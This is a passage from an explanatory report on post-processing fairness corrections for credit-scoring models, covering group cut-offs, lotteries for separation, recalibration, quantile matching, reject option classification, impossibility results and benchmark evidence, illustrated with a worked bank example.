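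*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this "levelling down" and proposes minimum rates instead of equal ones. If the bank had to approve at least 80% of good payers in every group, it could not comply by refusing more of them in group a.

### Why separation can require a lottery

Separation requires equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates, and a single cut-off for each group usually can't achieve both. With cut-offs of 660 for group a and 620 for group b, the true positive rates match, but the false positive rates are 30% and 40%. Moving either cut-off to equalise the false positive rates makes the true positive rates unequal.

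A group's ROC curve plots its true positive rate against its false positive rate for every plain cut-off. Separation requires both groups to have the same two rates, so plain cut-offs can achieve it only where the curves meet. In the example, group b's curve lies below group a's everywhere except at the two ends, where the bank approves nobody or everybody. If the two curves coincided, separate cut-offs would be enough, even if group b reached each point at a lower score.

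Tang and Zhang (2022) prove a general version in *Attainability and Optimality*. A rule that always gives the same answer to the same applicant data satisfies separation only if it approves the same share of good payers in every group and the same share of defaulters in every group. They describe this condition as very restrictive. They also show that, under mild assumptions, a lender that may use chance in its decisions can always satisfy separation while still making some use of the applicant's data.

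Chance helps because it lets a group leave its curve. Suppose the bank flips a weighted coin for each applicant and applies a low cut-off with probability $p$ and a high one otherwise. The group's true positive rate is then

$$p\,TPR(\text{low}) + (1-p)\,TPR(\text{high})$$

and the false positive rate follows the same formula. As $p$ changes, the group moves along the straight line between two points on its curve. By mixing cut-offs in this way the bank can reach every point between the curve and the diagonal that runs from "approve nobody" to "approve everybody". On the diagonal itself, the score has no influence. A lottery that approves 30% of applicants whatever their score gives a rate of 30% for good payers and defaulters alike.

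The points that both groups can reach are those under both curves. The best lie along the upper edge of this region, so the lower curve sets the limit at each false positive rate. The same is true with more than two groups, and adding a group can shrink the region but never enlarge it.

Suppose the bank chooses a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30%. These rates are halfway between group b's rates at cut-offs of 660 and 620, so the bank uses each cut-off with equal probability. It approves everyone in group b who scores 660 or above, refuses everyone below 620, and flips a coin for each of the 200 people in between.

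For group a, the same point lies below the curve, because at 660 the bank was already approving 80% of good payers with a false positive rate of 30%. The bank has to make its decisions about group a worse. It can use the 660 cut-off for a random 80% of applicants and approve 30% of the rest by lottery:

$$TPR_a = 0.8 \times 0.80 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.70$$
$$FPR_a = 0.8 \times 0.30 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.30$$

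Group a loses 80 good loans, while the number of its defaulters who get a loan stays at 60. Neither the bank nor group b benefits from those 80 refusals. Group b's gain comes from its own coin flips, which add 60 good loans and 40 bad ones. The error rates are now equal, but the bank has closed half of the original 20-point gap in true positive rates by treating good payers in group a worse.

| Rule | Group a: good loans, bad loans | Group b: good loans, bad loans | Adverse impact ratio | Profit |
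|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off at 660 | 640, 60 | 360, 80 | 0.63 | $202,000 |
| Equal opportunity at 80% | 640, 60 | 480, 160 | 0.91 | $182,000 |
| Equal opportunity at 60% | 480, 30 | 360, 80 | 0.86 | $175,000 |
| Separation at 70% and 30% | 560, 60 | 420, 120 | 0.87 | $168,000 |
| Separation at 80% and 40% | 640, 80 | 480, 160 | 0.89 | $168,000 |

The last row is another point that both groups can reach, and at these prices it earns the bank exactly as much. It differs from equal opportunity at 80% only in giving loans to 20 more people in group a who will default. Those loans bring group a's rate of bad loans up to group b's, but they cost the bank $14,000 and put 20 people into debt they can't repay. The change seems to help no one compared with equal opportunity. Good payers in both groups do better here than at 70% and 30%, though, so a bank that had to satisfy separation would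 have a reason to prefer this point.

### The linear programme

A lender may have only yes-or-no decisions, not the scores behind them, for instance if a vendor returns just "approve" or "decline". Hardt and colleagues treat this case first because the best correction is then the solution to a small linear programme, a problem whose objective and constraints are linear in the unknowns.

There are four unknowns. For each group $g$, let $u_g$ be the share of original approvals that the lender keeps, and $v_g$ the share of original refusals that it turns into approvals. The corrected rates are

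$$\widetilde{TPR}_g = u_g\,TPR_g + v_g\,(1-TPR_g)$$
$$\widetilde{FPR}_g = u_g\,FPR_g + v_g\,(1-FPR_g)$$

The lender minimises the cost of its mistakes,

$$\sum_g \big[\, G\,n_g\,(1-\widetilde{TPR}_g) + L\,m_g\,\widetilde{FPR}_g \,\big]$$

subject to $\widetilde{TPR}_a = \widetilde{TPR}_b$, $\widetilde{FPR}_a = \widetilde{FPR}_b$ and all four unknowns lying between 0 and 1. For equal opportunity, it drops the condition on false positive rates.

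With the bank's decisions at a cut-off of 660 and the same prices, the solution is $u_a = 10/13$, $v_a = 0$, $u_b = 1$ and $v_b = 1/26$. The bank keeps a random 77% of its approvals in group a and all of its approvals in group b. It also approves a random 4% of the people it had refused in group b. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 62% and a false positive rate of 23%, and the profit is about $161,500.

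That is $6,500 less than with the scores, because the programme has to draw its extra approvals in group b at random from everyone below 660, whereas a second cut-off at 620 selects the safer applicants. With the scores, the lender searches the whole region under both curves instead of a region built from one point per group. If the lender has a table with a limited number of cut-offs, this search is also a linear programme.

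The method also comes with a guarantee. If the score is the best possible prediction of repayment from the features and the group, then no other rule that satisfies the criterion, including one from a retrained model, can beat the corrected decisions. If the score is merely close to the best, the extra loss is at most

$$2\sqrt{2}\; d$$

where $d$ is the largest difference, at any cut-off, between the shares of people that the two scores would approve, compared separately for good payers and defaulters in each group. The loss here is on a scale on which a mistake costs at most 1. With $d$ at 2 percentage points, the bound is nearly 6% of the cost of the worst mistake, which is not very tight for a business with thin margins.

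A lender can't check this condition for a bought-in score because it doesn't see the features and so can't tell how much better a prediction from them could be. Scorers also leave race and sex out of their models, while the guarantee compares the score with a prediction that may use them. Tang and Zhang prove that a model trained with separation as a condition does at least as well as one whose yes-or-no decisions someone corrects afterwards. The guarantee therefore doesn't make post-processing as good as access to the model.

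### Objections to deciding by lottery

*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) collects the main objections. Ignoring information the lender already has is wasteful. Bad luck, rather than the uncertainty of a person's case, determines who loses out. And if the correction only makes decisions worse for the better-served group, the other group gains nothing.

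The example supports the complaint about luck, because the bank can refuse an applicant with a score of 800 and approve one with a score of 500. Of the 200 people in group a's lottery, 140 score 660 or above, and the bank refuses 98 of them. It approves 18 of the 60 who score lower.

The bank can avoid leaving clear cases to chance by using a mixture of two cut-offs, which Hardt and colleagues show is always enough to reach the chosen point. For group a, an equal mixture of 740 and 580 also gives 70% and 30%. The bank then approves everyone at 740 or above, refuses everyone below 580, and flips a coin for the rest. However, 400 people now face a coin flip instead of 200, and the bank still makes 80 fewer good loans. Several pairs of cut-offs usually work, and in their case study Hardt and colleagues choose the pair with the fewest people between them.

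Applicants can also undermine a lottery. Tang and Zhang note that someone between the two cut-offs could keep reapplying until they win. At even odds, 88% of them will have a loan after three attempts. If everyone did this, the lower cut-off would become the effective one, and group a would have rates of 90% and 50% against group b's 80% and 40%. A bank can prevent this by drawing once per applicant and keeping the result on file. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) addresses the problem more generally by replacing a randomised rule with a fixed one that approximately preserves its properties. An applicant between the cut-offs then gets the same answer every time, though that answer was still determined by chance.

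*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) notes that it's difficult or impossible to verify that a single decision was made at random, but that an auditor can test many decisions statistically. A regulator could therefore check whether a bank was randomizing its lending decisions, but a refused applicant could not check whether their own was random.

The same paper partly defends lotteries on the grounds that a strict ranking is also arbitrary when applicants are nearly identical. Choosing someone with a grade average of 3.91 over someone with 3.90 is essentially random. The same is true of a cut-off that separates a credit score of 660 from 659. This is a decent argument for coin flips within a narrow band around the cut-off, but not across a range as wide as 580 to 740.

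Noriega-Campero and colleagues propose collecting more information about people who are harder to classify. They tested this on survey data from 70,305 Mexican households, where the task was to identify poor families. Using more survey answers for the group that was harder to classify equalised both error rates without a lottery. A bank could ask for recent bank statements, for example. In another version of the method, the decision-maker keeps asking each person for information until the decision is clear enough, whatever the person's group. Both versions require more than changing how the lender uses the score, and they work only if the extra information predicts repayment.

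### The case study on US credit scores

Hardt and colleagues tried the method on Federal Reserve data from 2003 and 2004, before the 2008 financial crisis. The paper calls the scores FICO scores, but they are TransUnion's TransRisk scores. It also gives the sample as 301,536 scores, which is actually the number of credit records. *Classification*, which re-examines the same data, counts 174,047 people with both a score and an outcome: 133,165 white, 18,274 Black, 14,702 Hispanic and 7,906 Asian.

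On the Federal Reserve's scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is the median, the average scores were 54.8 for Asian people, 54.0 for non-Hispanic white people, 38.2 for Hispanic people and 25.6 for Black people.

Default again meant falling at least 90 days behind on any account. Under the Federal Reserve's version of this measure, 28% of people performed badly, compared with 3.4% of newly opened accounts under a narrower measure. Hardt and colleagues chose the any-account measure because it shows the difference between equal opportunity and separation more clearly.

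They then imagined a lender that breaks even at a score of 620, a common cut-off for prime loans, where 82% of people did not default on any account. For this lender, one default wipes out the gain from about 4.6 good loans (82/18). They compared five rules by the share of the maximum profit that each one keeps:

| Rule | How it sets the cut-offs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | In each group, at the score where 82% do not default | 100% |
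| Race-blind | One cut-off, at the score where 82% of everyone do not default | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Same approval rate for good payers in every group | 92.8% |
| Separation | Two cut-offs per group, with a lottery between them | 80.2% |
| Independence | Same approval rate in every group | 69.8% |

The maximum-profit rule already uses race to increase the lender's profit. Black borrowers in the Federal Reserve's data defaulted more often than others with similar scores, so this rule would generally set a higher cut-off for them. Most lenders use a single cut-off, so the race-blind row is the better starting point for them. Compared with that row, equal opportunity lowers profit by 6.5 percentage points of the maximum and separation lowers it by 19.1.

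Under the race-blind rule, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default. Independence reversed this. Separation was so expensive because the score predicted default most accurately for white people, and separation doesn't let the lender use that extra accuracy. Hardt and colleagues write that it "must classify everyone as poorly as the hardest group". Separation also made lending more cautious overall, so good payers in every group found it slightly harder to get a loan. Hardt and colleagues argue that such costs give the score's user a reason to improve it, but a lender that buys in its score can't do so. The section on what a lender can obtain from the scorer discusses who bears these costs.

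These percentages are poor forecasts of what a real bank would lose, because the imagined lender loses money when a borrower defaults on any account, including another lender's. Hardt and colleagues note that a score of 620 corresponded to a default rate of only about 2% on an individual new loan. *Classification* repeats the exercise with a default costing six times the gain on a good loan, but leaves out the profit figures. One reason it gives is that the choice of costs is arbitrary. Another is that the score could not be retrained for each rule using only summary data, so the results may overstate what fairness costs. The second reason matters less to a lender that buys its score and cannot retrain it.

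The error rates in *Classification* are more informative. At maximum profit, the true positive rate for Asian people was twice that for Black people. With equal approval rates, the false positive rate, which is the share of people who were going to default but would have received loans, was more than three times as high for Black people as for Asian people.

Which rule earns more can also vary from one lender's applicants to another's, so a lender has to compare the rules on its own applicants. In the simulation by Wattenberg and colleagues, where both groups are equally likely to repay but their scores are distributed differently, independence earns slightly more than equal opportunity.

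### Keeping the rates equal

Cut-offs that equalise the rates in last year's records won't equalise them exactly among next year's applicants. With 600 good payers on record, a true positive rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. With 50, it is 11. Mishler and colleagues extend the linear programme to treat the rates as estimates, and they replace exact equality with a tolerated gap:

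$$|TPR_a - TPR_b| \le \epsilon_1 \qquad |FPR_a - FPR_b| \le \epsilon_2$$

A tolerance also saves money. If the bank in the example accepts a 10-point gap in true positive rates and sets no limit on false positive rates, it can raise group b's true positive rate to 70% by flipping a coin to decide each group b application with a score between 620 and 660. This costs $10,000 instead of $20,000.

A change in lending policy can also undo the correction. *findr* (2026) warns that group cut-offs that satisfy a criterion at one operating point may not satisfy it at another, and that lenders move their cut-offs as their capacity and appetite for risk change. Suppose the bank becomes more cautious and raises both cut-offs by 100 points, from 660 to 760 and from 620 to 720. Group b's true positive rate is now 30%, and nothing ensures that group a's is the same. The bank has to use the curves to find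 new cut-offs. The remedy in *findr* is to train the credit model so that the groups' whole score distributions are closer together, which only the scorer can do.

The software is free and simple to use. *Credit Loan Decisions*, a tutorial for the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, applies the method to 2005 data on 30,000 credit card holders in Taiwan, with an artificial feature added to make the model less accurate for women. After the correction, the share of good payers refused differed between men and women by 0.3 percentage points, and the share of defaulters approved differed by 3.6 points. But for men and women combined, the share of good payers refused rose from 21% to 27%, and the share of defaulters approved rose from 19% to 21%. Accuracy fell for men. This is only a demonstration, and the next section covers systematic benchmarks.

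Equal approval rates for good payers also don't ensure that each group can borrow similar amounts. *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* (2025) gives an artificial loan example in which corrections for separation and for independence both widened the gap in average funding between two groups. With error rates fully equalised, the gap was $25,384. A lender that decides on amounts as well as approvals would also have to compare the amounts it lends to each group.

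## Recalibrating scores and relabelling borderline applicants

Group cut-offs do not change the score. A lender can also convert scores to new values separately for each group, or keep the scores and change decisions only for applicants near the cut-off. Researchers have tested three such corrections on credit data: calibration by group, quantile matching and reject option classification.

If the bank approves loans with a single cut-off on the corrected number, each of the three amounts to a pair of group cut-offs on the original score. They differ in how they place those cut-offs: at the same repayment probability, at the same rank within the group, or at a set distance on either side of the old cut-off. The bank must know the applicant's group when it decides, as Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes*, point out for reject option and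 for a form of quantile matching. The legal objection to group cut-offs therefore applies here too, and it leads Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, to insist on one cut-off for everybody. (The next section covers corrections that work this way.)

### Calibration by group

A bank's calibration curves may show that borrowers with a score of 660 have different repayment rates in two groups. To correct this, the bank converts scores into repayment probabilities separately for each group, using the scores, groups and repayment records of past borrowers.

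Platt scaling does the conversion by logistic regression. For group $g$ and score $s$,

$$\hat p_g(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_g+\beta_g s)}}$$

where the regression chooses $\alpha_g$ and $\beta_g$ to fit the group's repayment record. Suppose $\beta$ comes out at 0.01733 in both groups, which means that the odds of repaying double every 40 points, while $\alpha$ is −10.40 for group a and −9.70 for group b. An applicant with a score of 660 then has a 74% chance of repaying in group a and an 85% chance in group b. If the bank wants a chance of at least 80%, its cut-off is 680 for group a and 640 for group b.

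Platt scaling assumes that the log-odds of repaying rise in a straight line with the score. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of repayment. Among all functions $f_g$ that never decrease, it picks the one that minimises

$$\sum_{i \in g} \big(y_i - f_g(s_i)\big)^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if borrower $i$ repaid and 0 if not. In practice, the algorithm merges neighbouring scores wherever the repayment rate dips. Suppose the bank has 100 borrowers at each of the scores 620, 640, 660 and 680, and that 70, 82, 78 and 90 of them repaid. The algorithm pools the middle two, so the probabilities are 70%, 80%, 80% and 90%. This flexibility makes isotonic regression more likely to follow chance variation when a group has few borrowers.

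Both methods are weakest below the old cut-off, where the bank has few or no borrowers. Platt scaling extends its curve downwards. Isotonic regression does not define estimates for scores lower than any in the data, and software usually gives them the lowest fitted value. A bank considering lowering group b's cut-off needs good estimates in this range.

Recalibration can also widen the gap between groups. It has the same effect as the maximum-profit rule in the case study by Hardt and colleagues, which would generally set a higher cut-off for Black people.

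A calibrated score can be useless. If 60% of group b repay, a bank could assign a probability of 60% to every member of the group and be perfectly calibrated. With a cut-off of 70%, it would refuse them all. Something similar can happen by accident when a score predicts poorly for one group. The estimated $\beta_b$ is small, the probabilities bunch around the group's average, and the bank can no longer distinguish the group's good payers from the rest.

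Calibration also does not ensure that approved borrowers repay at the same rate in every group. Benger and Ligett show this with the credit data that Hardt and colleagues used, limited to white and Black people. When they used calibrated scores to make the most accurate decisions, 91% of approved white people repaid but only 79% of approved Black people did. An algorithm that forces the groups to match brought both figures to 91% and reduced accuracy from 88.2% to 86.8%. It also raised the share of refused people who would have repaid, from 20% for white people and 13% for Black people to 23% for both groups.

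### Matching the distributions of scores

Quantile matching gives people the same corrected score if they are at the same percentile within their own groups. The bank needs only its applicants' scores and groups, not repayment records, so it doesn't matter that refused applicants have no repayment outcomes.

Let $F_g(s)$ be the share of group $g$ that scores $s$ or lower, and let $F_g^{-1}(u)$ be the score at rank $u$. The corrected score is

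$$s' = w_a F_a^{-1}(u) + w_b F_b^{-1}(u), \qquad u = F_g(s)$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the groups' shares of all applicants. The bank looks up the applicant's rank, finds the score at that rank in each group, and takes the weighted average. This comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. Of all the distributions that the two groups could share, this one requires the smallest average squared change in scores.

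Suppose the groups are equally large, with scores spread evenly from 620 to 780 in group a and from 580 to 740 in group b. A cut-off of 680 approves 62.5% of group a and 37.5% of group b. The middle applicant scores 700 in group a and 660 in group b. Recalibration gives both a score of 680, so the same cut-off then approves half of each group.

The usual measure of how far apart two such distributions are is the Wasserstein distance, which for scores is the average gap between people of equal rank:

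$$W = \int_0^1 \big|F_a^{-1}(u) - F_b^{-1}(u)\big|\,du$$

Here the correction reduces this measure from 40 points to 0. One reason to prefer it to a comparison of averages, given in *findr*, is that two groups can have the same average score but different spreads, and so differ in how many people clear a given cut-off. *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) proposes corrections based on such measures for financial institutions that want to avoid retraining.

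Unlike the cut-offs in the previous section, matching the whole distribution keeps approval rates equal if the bank later moves its cut-off from 680 to 720, provided that its applicants haven't changed. The bank can also correct the scores partially by averaging the old and new scores. In the example, a half-way correction approves 56% of group a and 44% of group b, which raises the adverse impact ratio from 0.60 to 0.78. *The more the merrier* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) describes a related method that adjusts the features before training, in which the user can also choose how much to correct.

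However, the corrected score is no longer a reliable measure of risk. If the original score was calibrated, with an 80% chance of repayment at 660 and 89% at 700, a corrected score of 680 means an 89% chance in group a and 80% in group b. A bank that sets interest rates by the corrected score will charge both applicants the same, although the one in group b is about twice as likely to default. The bank should set rates by the original score instead, but that would leave the difference in rates between the groups unchanged.

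Equal approval rates are also a weak test of fairness, as the example of the careless employer showed. A bank that cares more about equal opportunity can match the scores of good payers instead. Let $F_{g,1}$ be the distribution of scores among people in group $g$ who would repay. The bank leaves group a's scores alone and gives everyone in group b the score

$$s' = F_{a,1}^{-1}\big(F_{b,1}(s)\big)$$

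True positive rates are then equal at every cut-off. This version requires repayment records, which have gaps. It also cannot be extended to separation, because defaulters would generally need a different conversion and the bank doesn't know which applicants will default. The scorer, by contrast, knows the outcomes in its training data, so it can use the training method in *findr* to match good payers and defaulters separately.

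### Reject option classification

Reject option classification changes decisions only for applicants the bank is unsure about. The bank approves those in the disadvantaged group and refuses those in the other group. The name comes from the idea that a classifier can leave doubtful cases unclassified.

The inputs are a repayment probability $p$ and the applicant's group. In the standard form, which Pérez-Peralta and colleagues use, a case is doubtful if

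$$\max(p,\; 1-p) < \theta$$

With $\theta = 0.6$, the band runs from 40% to 60%. That suits a task in which both kinds of mistake are equally bad, but lending isn't like that. The bank from the previous section gains $300 on a good loan and loses $700 on a default, so it breaks even at 70%. Its band should lie around that point:

$$|p - 0.7| < w$$

The argument for changing these decisions rather than others is that they cost the least. Reversing a decision about an applicant with repayment probability $p$ costs the bank an expected

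$$|300p - 700(1-p)| = |1000p - 700| \text{ dollars}$$

which is nothing at 70%, $50 at 65% and $200 at 50%. The argument depends on the probabilities being right for both groups near the cut-off, so a bank may have to recalibrate before it can use the method.

If the doubtful band is too wide, it can reverse the gap in true positive rates instead of closing it. Suppose the band covers scores from 620 up to 720, so the bank now approves group b from 620 and group a only from 720. According to the table of rates in the previous section, the true positive rate falls from 80% to 60% in group a and rises from 60% to 80% in group b. The bank's profit also falls, from $202,000 to $155,000. A narrower band would do better, but the method does not specify a width, so the bank has to try several on past loans and check the error rates each time.

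The method also takes loans away from group a by design. In the example, 160 of group a's good payers lose their loans, and the bank refuses an applicant in group a with a score of 719 while approving one in group b with 620. The bank could avoid these refusals by relabelling only group b's applicants, which would turn the method into a lower cut-off for group b.

### Why the lender has to choose a criterion

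The three corrections have different goals. When groups repay at different rates, a bank cannot combine the corrections into a score that is calibrated within groups and also satisfies separation, unless the score predicts perfectly.

In a small example of the problem, two groups each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 would repay in group a and 600 in group b. The score gives each applicant a repayment probability of either 90% or 40%, and these probabilities are accurate for both groups.

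| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants at 90%: repay, default | 720, 80 | 360, 40 |
| Applicants at 40%: repay, default | 80, 120 | 240, 360 |
| True positive rate if the bank approves at 90% | 720 of 800 = 90% | 360 of 600 = 60% |
| False positive rate if the bank approves at 90% | 80 of 200 = 40% | 40 of 400 = 10% |
| Average score of good payers | 85% | 70% |
| Average score of defaulters | 60% | 45% |

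The score is perfectly calibrated, yet good payers in group b are much less likely to get a loan. The bank could make the true positive rates equal by also approving a random three quarters of the group b applicants who have a 40% chance of repaying. But group b's false positive rate would then rise from 10% to 78%, and only 64% of its approved borrowers would repay, compared with 90% in group a.

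Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove that, except in special cases, no score can meet three conditions at once: calibration within groups, the same average score for good payers in both groups, and the same average score for defaulters in both groups. The last two extend the idea of separation from decisions to scores.

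The core of the proof takes a few lines. Let $r$ be the share of a group that would repay, $x$ the average score of its good payers and $y$ the average score of its defaulters. If the score is a calibrated probability, its average over the whole group must equal the share that repays:

$$r x + (1-r)\,y = r \quad\Longrightarrow\quad y = \frac{r}{1-r}\,(1-x)$$

Under the last two conditions, $x$ and $y$ are the same for both groups. If $r$ differs, the equation can hold for both groups only when $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, which means prediction is perfect, with every good payer scoring 100% and every defaulter 0%. Without perfect prediction, the conditions can all hold only if the groups repay at the same rate.

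Alexandra Chouldechova found a related conflict for yes-or-no decisions in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Let $v$ be the share of approved applicants who repay. By simple counting,

$$FPR = TPR \times \frac{r}{1-r} \times \frac{1-v}{v}$$

If a bank approves 80% of good payers in both groups, and 90% of approved applicants repay in both, then the false positive rate is 36% in group a and 13% in group b. The bank can set any two of these three rates across groups, and each group's overall repayment rate then determines the third.

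These results don't depend on how the bank arrives at its scores. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the results also apply to human judgement, so replacing the score with loan officers would not help. They also prove that a score can come arbitrarily close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' repayment rates are nearly equal. Compromise is still possible when the rates differ little, and Kozodoi and colleagues found in their tests that several criteria could hold approximately at once.

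Independence also conflicts with the other criteria. Narla (2026) notes in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* that when repayment rates differ between groups, decisions that carry any information about repayment cannot satisfy both independence and separation. The bank therefore has to choose between criteria. Calibration matters most where the bank uses the score to set prices or loan limits. Equal opportunity addresses the complaint of a creditworthy applicant whom the bank refused. The theorems don't show which is better, and Kleinberg and colleagues state that they make no recommendation.

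### What the corrections cost in the benchmark by Kozodoi and colleagues

Formulas can't tell a bank how well these methods work on real loans. The most useful early evidence comes from Kozodoi and colleagues, who compared fairness methods of all three types on seven credit data sets. They applied the methods to four kinds of base model and used age as the protected trait, with people under 25 as the protected group. Their results show the average change against a scorecard without any fairness correction:

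| Method | Needs access to training | Profit | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject option | No | −31% | about 75% better |
| Platt scaling by group | No | −27% | worse |
| Equalized odds correction | No | −60% | worse |
| Best in-training method | Yes | −4% | 9% better |

They measured profit by what a scorecard adds compared with approving everyone. Refusing a future defaulter saves the share $\lambda$ of the loan that the bank would have lost. Refusing a good payer gives up the return $R$. If a share $\pi$ of applicants would repay, the profit per dollar applied for at cut-off $t$ is

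$$P(t, \lambda) = \lambda\,(1-\pi)\,P(S<t \mid Y=0) \;-\; R\,\pi\,P(S<t \mid Y=1)$$

The bank doesn't know in advance how much of a defaulted loan it will recover, so the measure, called expected maximum profit, finds the best cut-off for each value of $\lambda$ and averages the resulting profits over the likely values.

With a cut-off of 660, the bank in the running example rejects 460 defaulters and 400 good payers, which adds 460 × $700 − 400 × $300 = $202,000 to its profit. That is its whole profit, because it would break even if it approved everyone. A bank that would make money without a scorecard would lose a smaller share of its total profit than the percentages in the table.

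Reject option was the only one of the three output corrections that made error rates more equal, and it cost almost a third of the profit. Platt scaling unsurprisingly failed to improve separation, since the theorem shows that calibration conflicts with it. Its loss of profit is harder to explain. Recalibration keeps the order of applicants within each group and should help a bank compare applicants across groups, so in principle it should not reduce profit. The most likely explanation is that the fitted curves were inaccurate, perhaps because there were few people under 25 to fit them on.

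The result for equalized odds is the most discouraging, because this method is meant to equalize error rates. It guarantees equal rates only on the data the bank uses to fit it. The usual software also works from yes-or-no decisions rather than scores, which cost the bank in the running example another $6,500.

Kozodoi and colleagues also found that a moderate reduction in unfairness costs only about 5% of profit. The methods that balanced profit and fairness well work during model training, so this figure is closer to the cost for a lender that builds its own model than for one that buys in a score.

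### What later tests found

Later benchmarks consistently show that access to training helps, but their results for the individual output corrections conflict, partly because they measure success differently.

Pérez-Peralta and colleagues tested the same three output corrections on simulated data and on the German credit data set of 1,000 applicants, again with age 25 as the dividing line. Unlike in the earlier benchmark, Platt scaling did well on separation, and many of the fairest combinations of methods included it. But its decisions were right for only 49% of the German applicants, compared with 64% for reject option. Approving everyone would have been right for 70%, the share who repaid.

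Their measure of separation explains some of this. In the notation used here, it is

$$\tfrac12\,\big|(FPR_b - FPR_a) - (TPR_b - TPR_a)\big|$$

so a difference in one rate can cancel a difference in the other. A bank that approved 90% of one group and 30% of the other by lottery would get a perfect result. For the bank in the running example, the measure is 5 points with a single cut-off of 660, and still 5 points after the bank lowers group b's cut-off to 620 and equalises the true positive rates. A method that makes decisions close to random can therefore look fair. The apparent success of Platt scaling is weak evidence against the earlier result.

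In *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems*, Thu, Doan and colleagues (2024) applied the equalized odds correction to four ordinary models on each of five data sets, with sex as the protected trait. They added up the gaps between the sexes in true and false positive rates. The correction widened the total gap in 9 of the 20 runs, narrowed it in 6 (once very slightly) and left it unchanged in 5. This supports the poor result that Kozodoi and colleagues reported.

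The correction seems to work better on larger data sets. On the two smallest, with 678 and 1,000 people, it widened the gap in five of eight runs and never narrowed it. On the two largest, with 30,000 and 38,896 people, it narrowed the gap in four of eight runs, in one case from 13.4 points to 2.3, and widened it in three, by no more than 2.6 points. Each result comes from a single split of the data, and the smallest test set had only about 200 people, so some of these changes are surely noise. Still, if a bank has few records in one group, the correction will probably fit the noise in those records too. A variant designed to preserve calibration did no better, widening the gap in 9 of 20 runs.

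Thu and colleagues recommend AdaFair, an in-training method that was the most accurate, or close to it, on four of the five data sets. On the largest data set, it had no gap between men and women, but its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of good payers and defaulters it classified correctly, was 50%. A model that gives everyone the same answer gets exactly that result, and although it treats men and women equally, it is no use to a lender.

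Narla ran eight tests on seven sources of data from several fields. The two tests on lending show how a correction can do harm when there is little to correct. One used loans from the US platform Lending Club, with borrowers grouped into quarters by income. The uncorrected model predicted default for under 4% of borrowers overall, but 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter as for the richest. Fairlearn's group cut-offs, set for independence, brought that ratio to 0.97 by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, twice the actual default rate. A lender following these predictions would have refused roughly ten times as many people, while the gap in approval rates would have narrowed only from 2.4 to 1.8 percentage points.

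The fairness condition is only partly responsible for this, because the software also switched from the model's standard cut-off to the one with the best balanced accuracy. Narla did not test that change by itself. A bank that used its own profit figures to choose cut-offs would be unlikely to refuse 40% of applicants by accident. The general pattern in the study is more informative. Across all fields, the correction reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it began above 20 percentage points (five of them from a data set that the study used twice). It increased the gap in 3 of the 4 cases where it began below 5 points, all four of which were lending models. Most of the failures among the larger gaps came from groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data.

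Narla also found that corrections can fail when the analyst fits them on the records that trained the model. A model that has nearly memorised its training records is much more accurate on them than on new applicants, so cut-offs chosen on those records end up in the wrong place. With cut-offs chosen on fresh data, one model for predicting students' results had a gap of 0.7 points instead of 36. A lender that buys its score has an advantage, because its own loans were at most a small part of the scorer's training data.

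The newest tests of methods that act before or during training look much more encouraging. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) uses 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. Under a neural network, the marginalised group, identified from surnames and postcodes, had an adverse impact ratio of 0.58. Reweighting the training data raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random good payer above a random defaulter, by 1.1 points. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), which compares many models on data including US mortgage applications, also observes that models with similar accuracy but smaller approval gaps often exist, though a lender can look for them only if it can train models.

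None of these later studies measures profit, so none can confirm or refute the 31% loss from reject option. Kpatcha (2025), in *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Machine Learning-Based Probability of Default Modeling*, for example, reports large gains in fairness at little cost from tuning a cut-off, but counts the cost in balanced accuracy. That measure gives the same weight to the share of good payers refused as to the share of defaulters approved, whatever each mistake costs the bank. The researchers also trained the models they corrected, usually on data much like the test data, whereas a bought-in score comes from other people's loans and a different definition of default. (The section on what changing the output cannot repair describes a test under a vendor's actual constraints, in a college.)

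The benchmarks also reveal little about what happens to applicants after a refusal. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) examines how much refused applicants would have to change their finances to be approved, and whether that burden differs between groups. In tests on credit data, changing the training data often made approval rates or true positive rates more equal without making this burden more equal. A lender that corrects its decisions would have to check separately how far refused applicants in each group now fall below the cut-off.

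## Corrections that do not use the applicant's group

The corrections in the previous two sections all require the lender to know an applicant's group when it decides. US credit law is an obstacle to such corrections for race or sex. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 1691*, bars lenders from discriminating in any part of their dealings with an applicant because of sex, age, marital status, race, color, religion or national origin. This includes the criteria a lender uses to evaluate creditworthiness, according to the CFPB's *§ 1002.4 General rules*, part of the regulation that implements the Act (Regulation B), so the ban also applies to cut-offs.

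### What the law rules out

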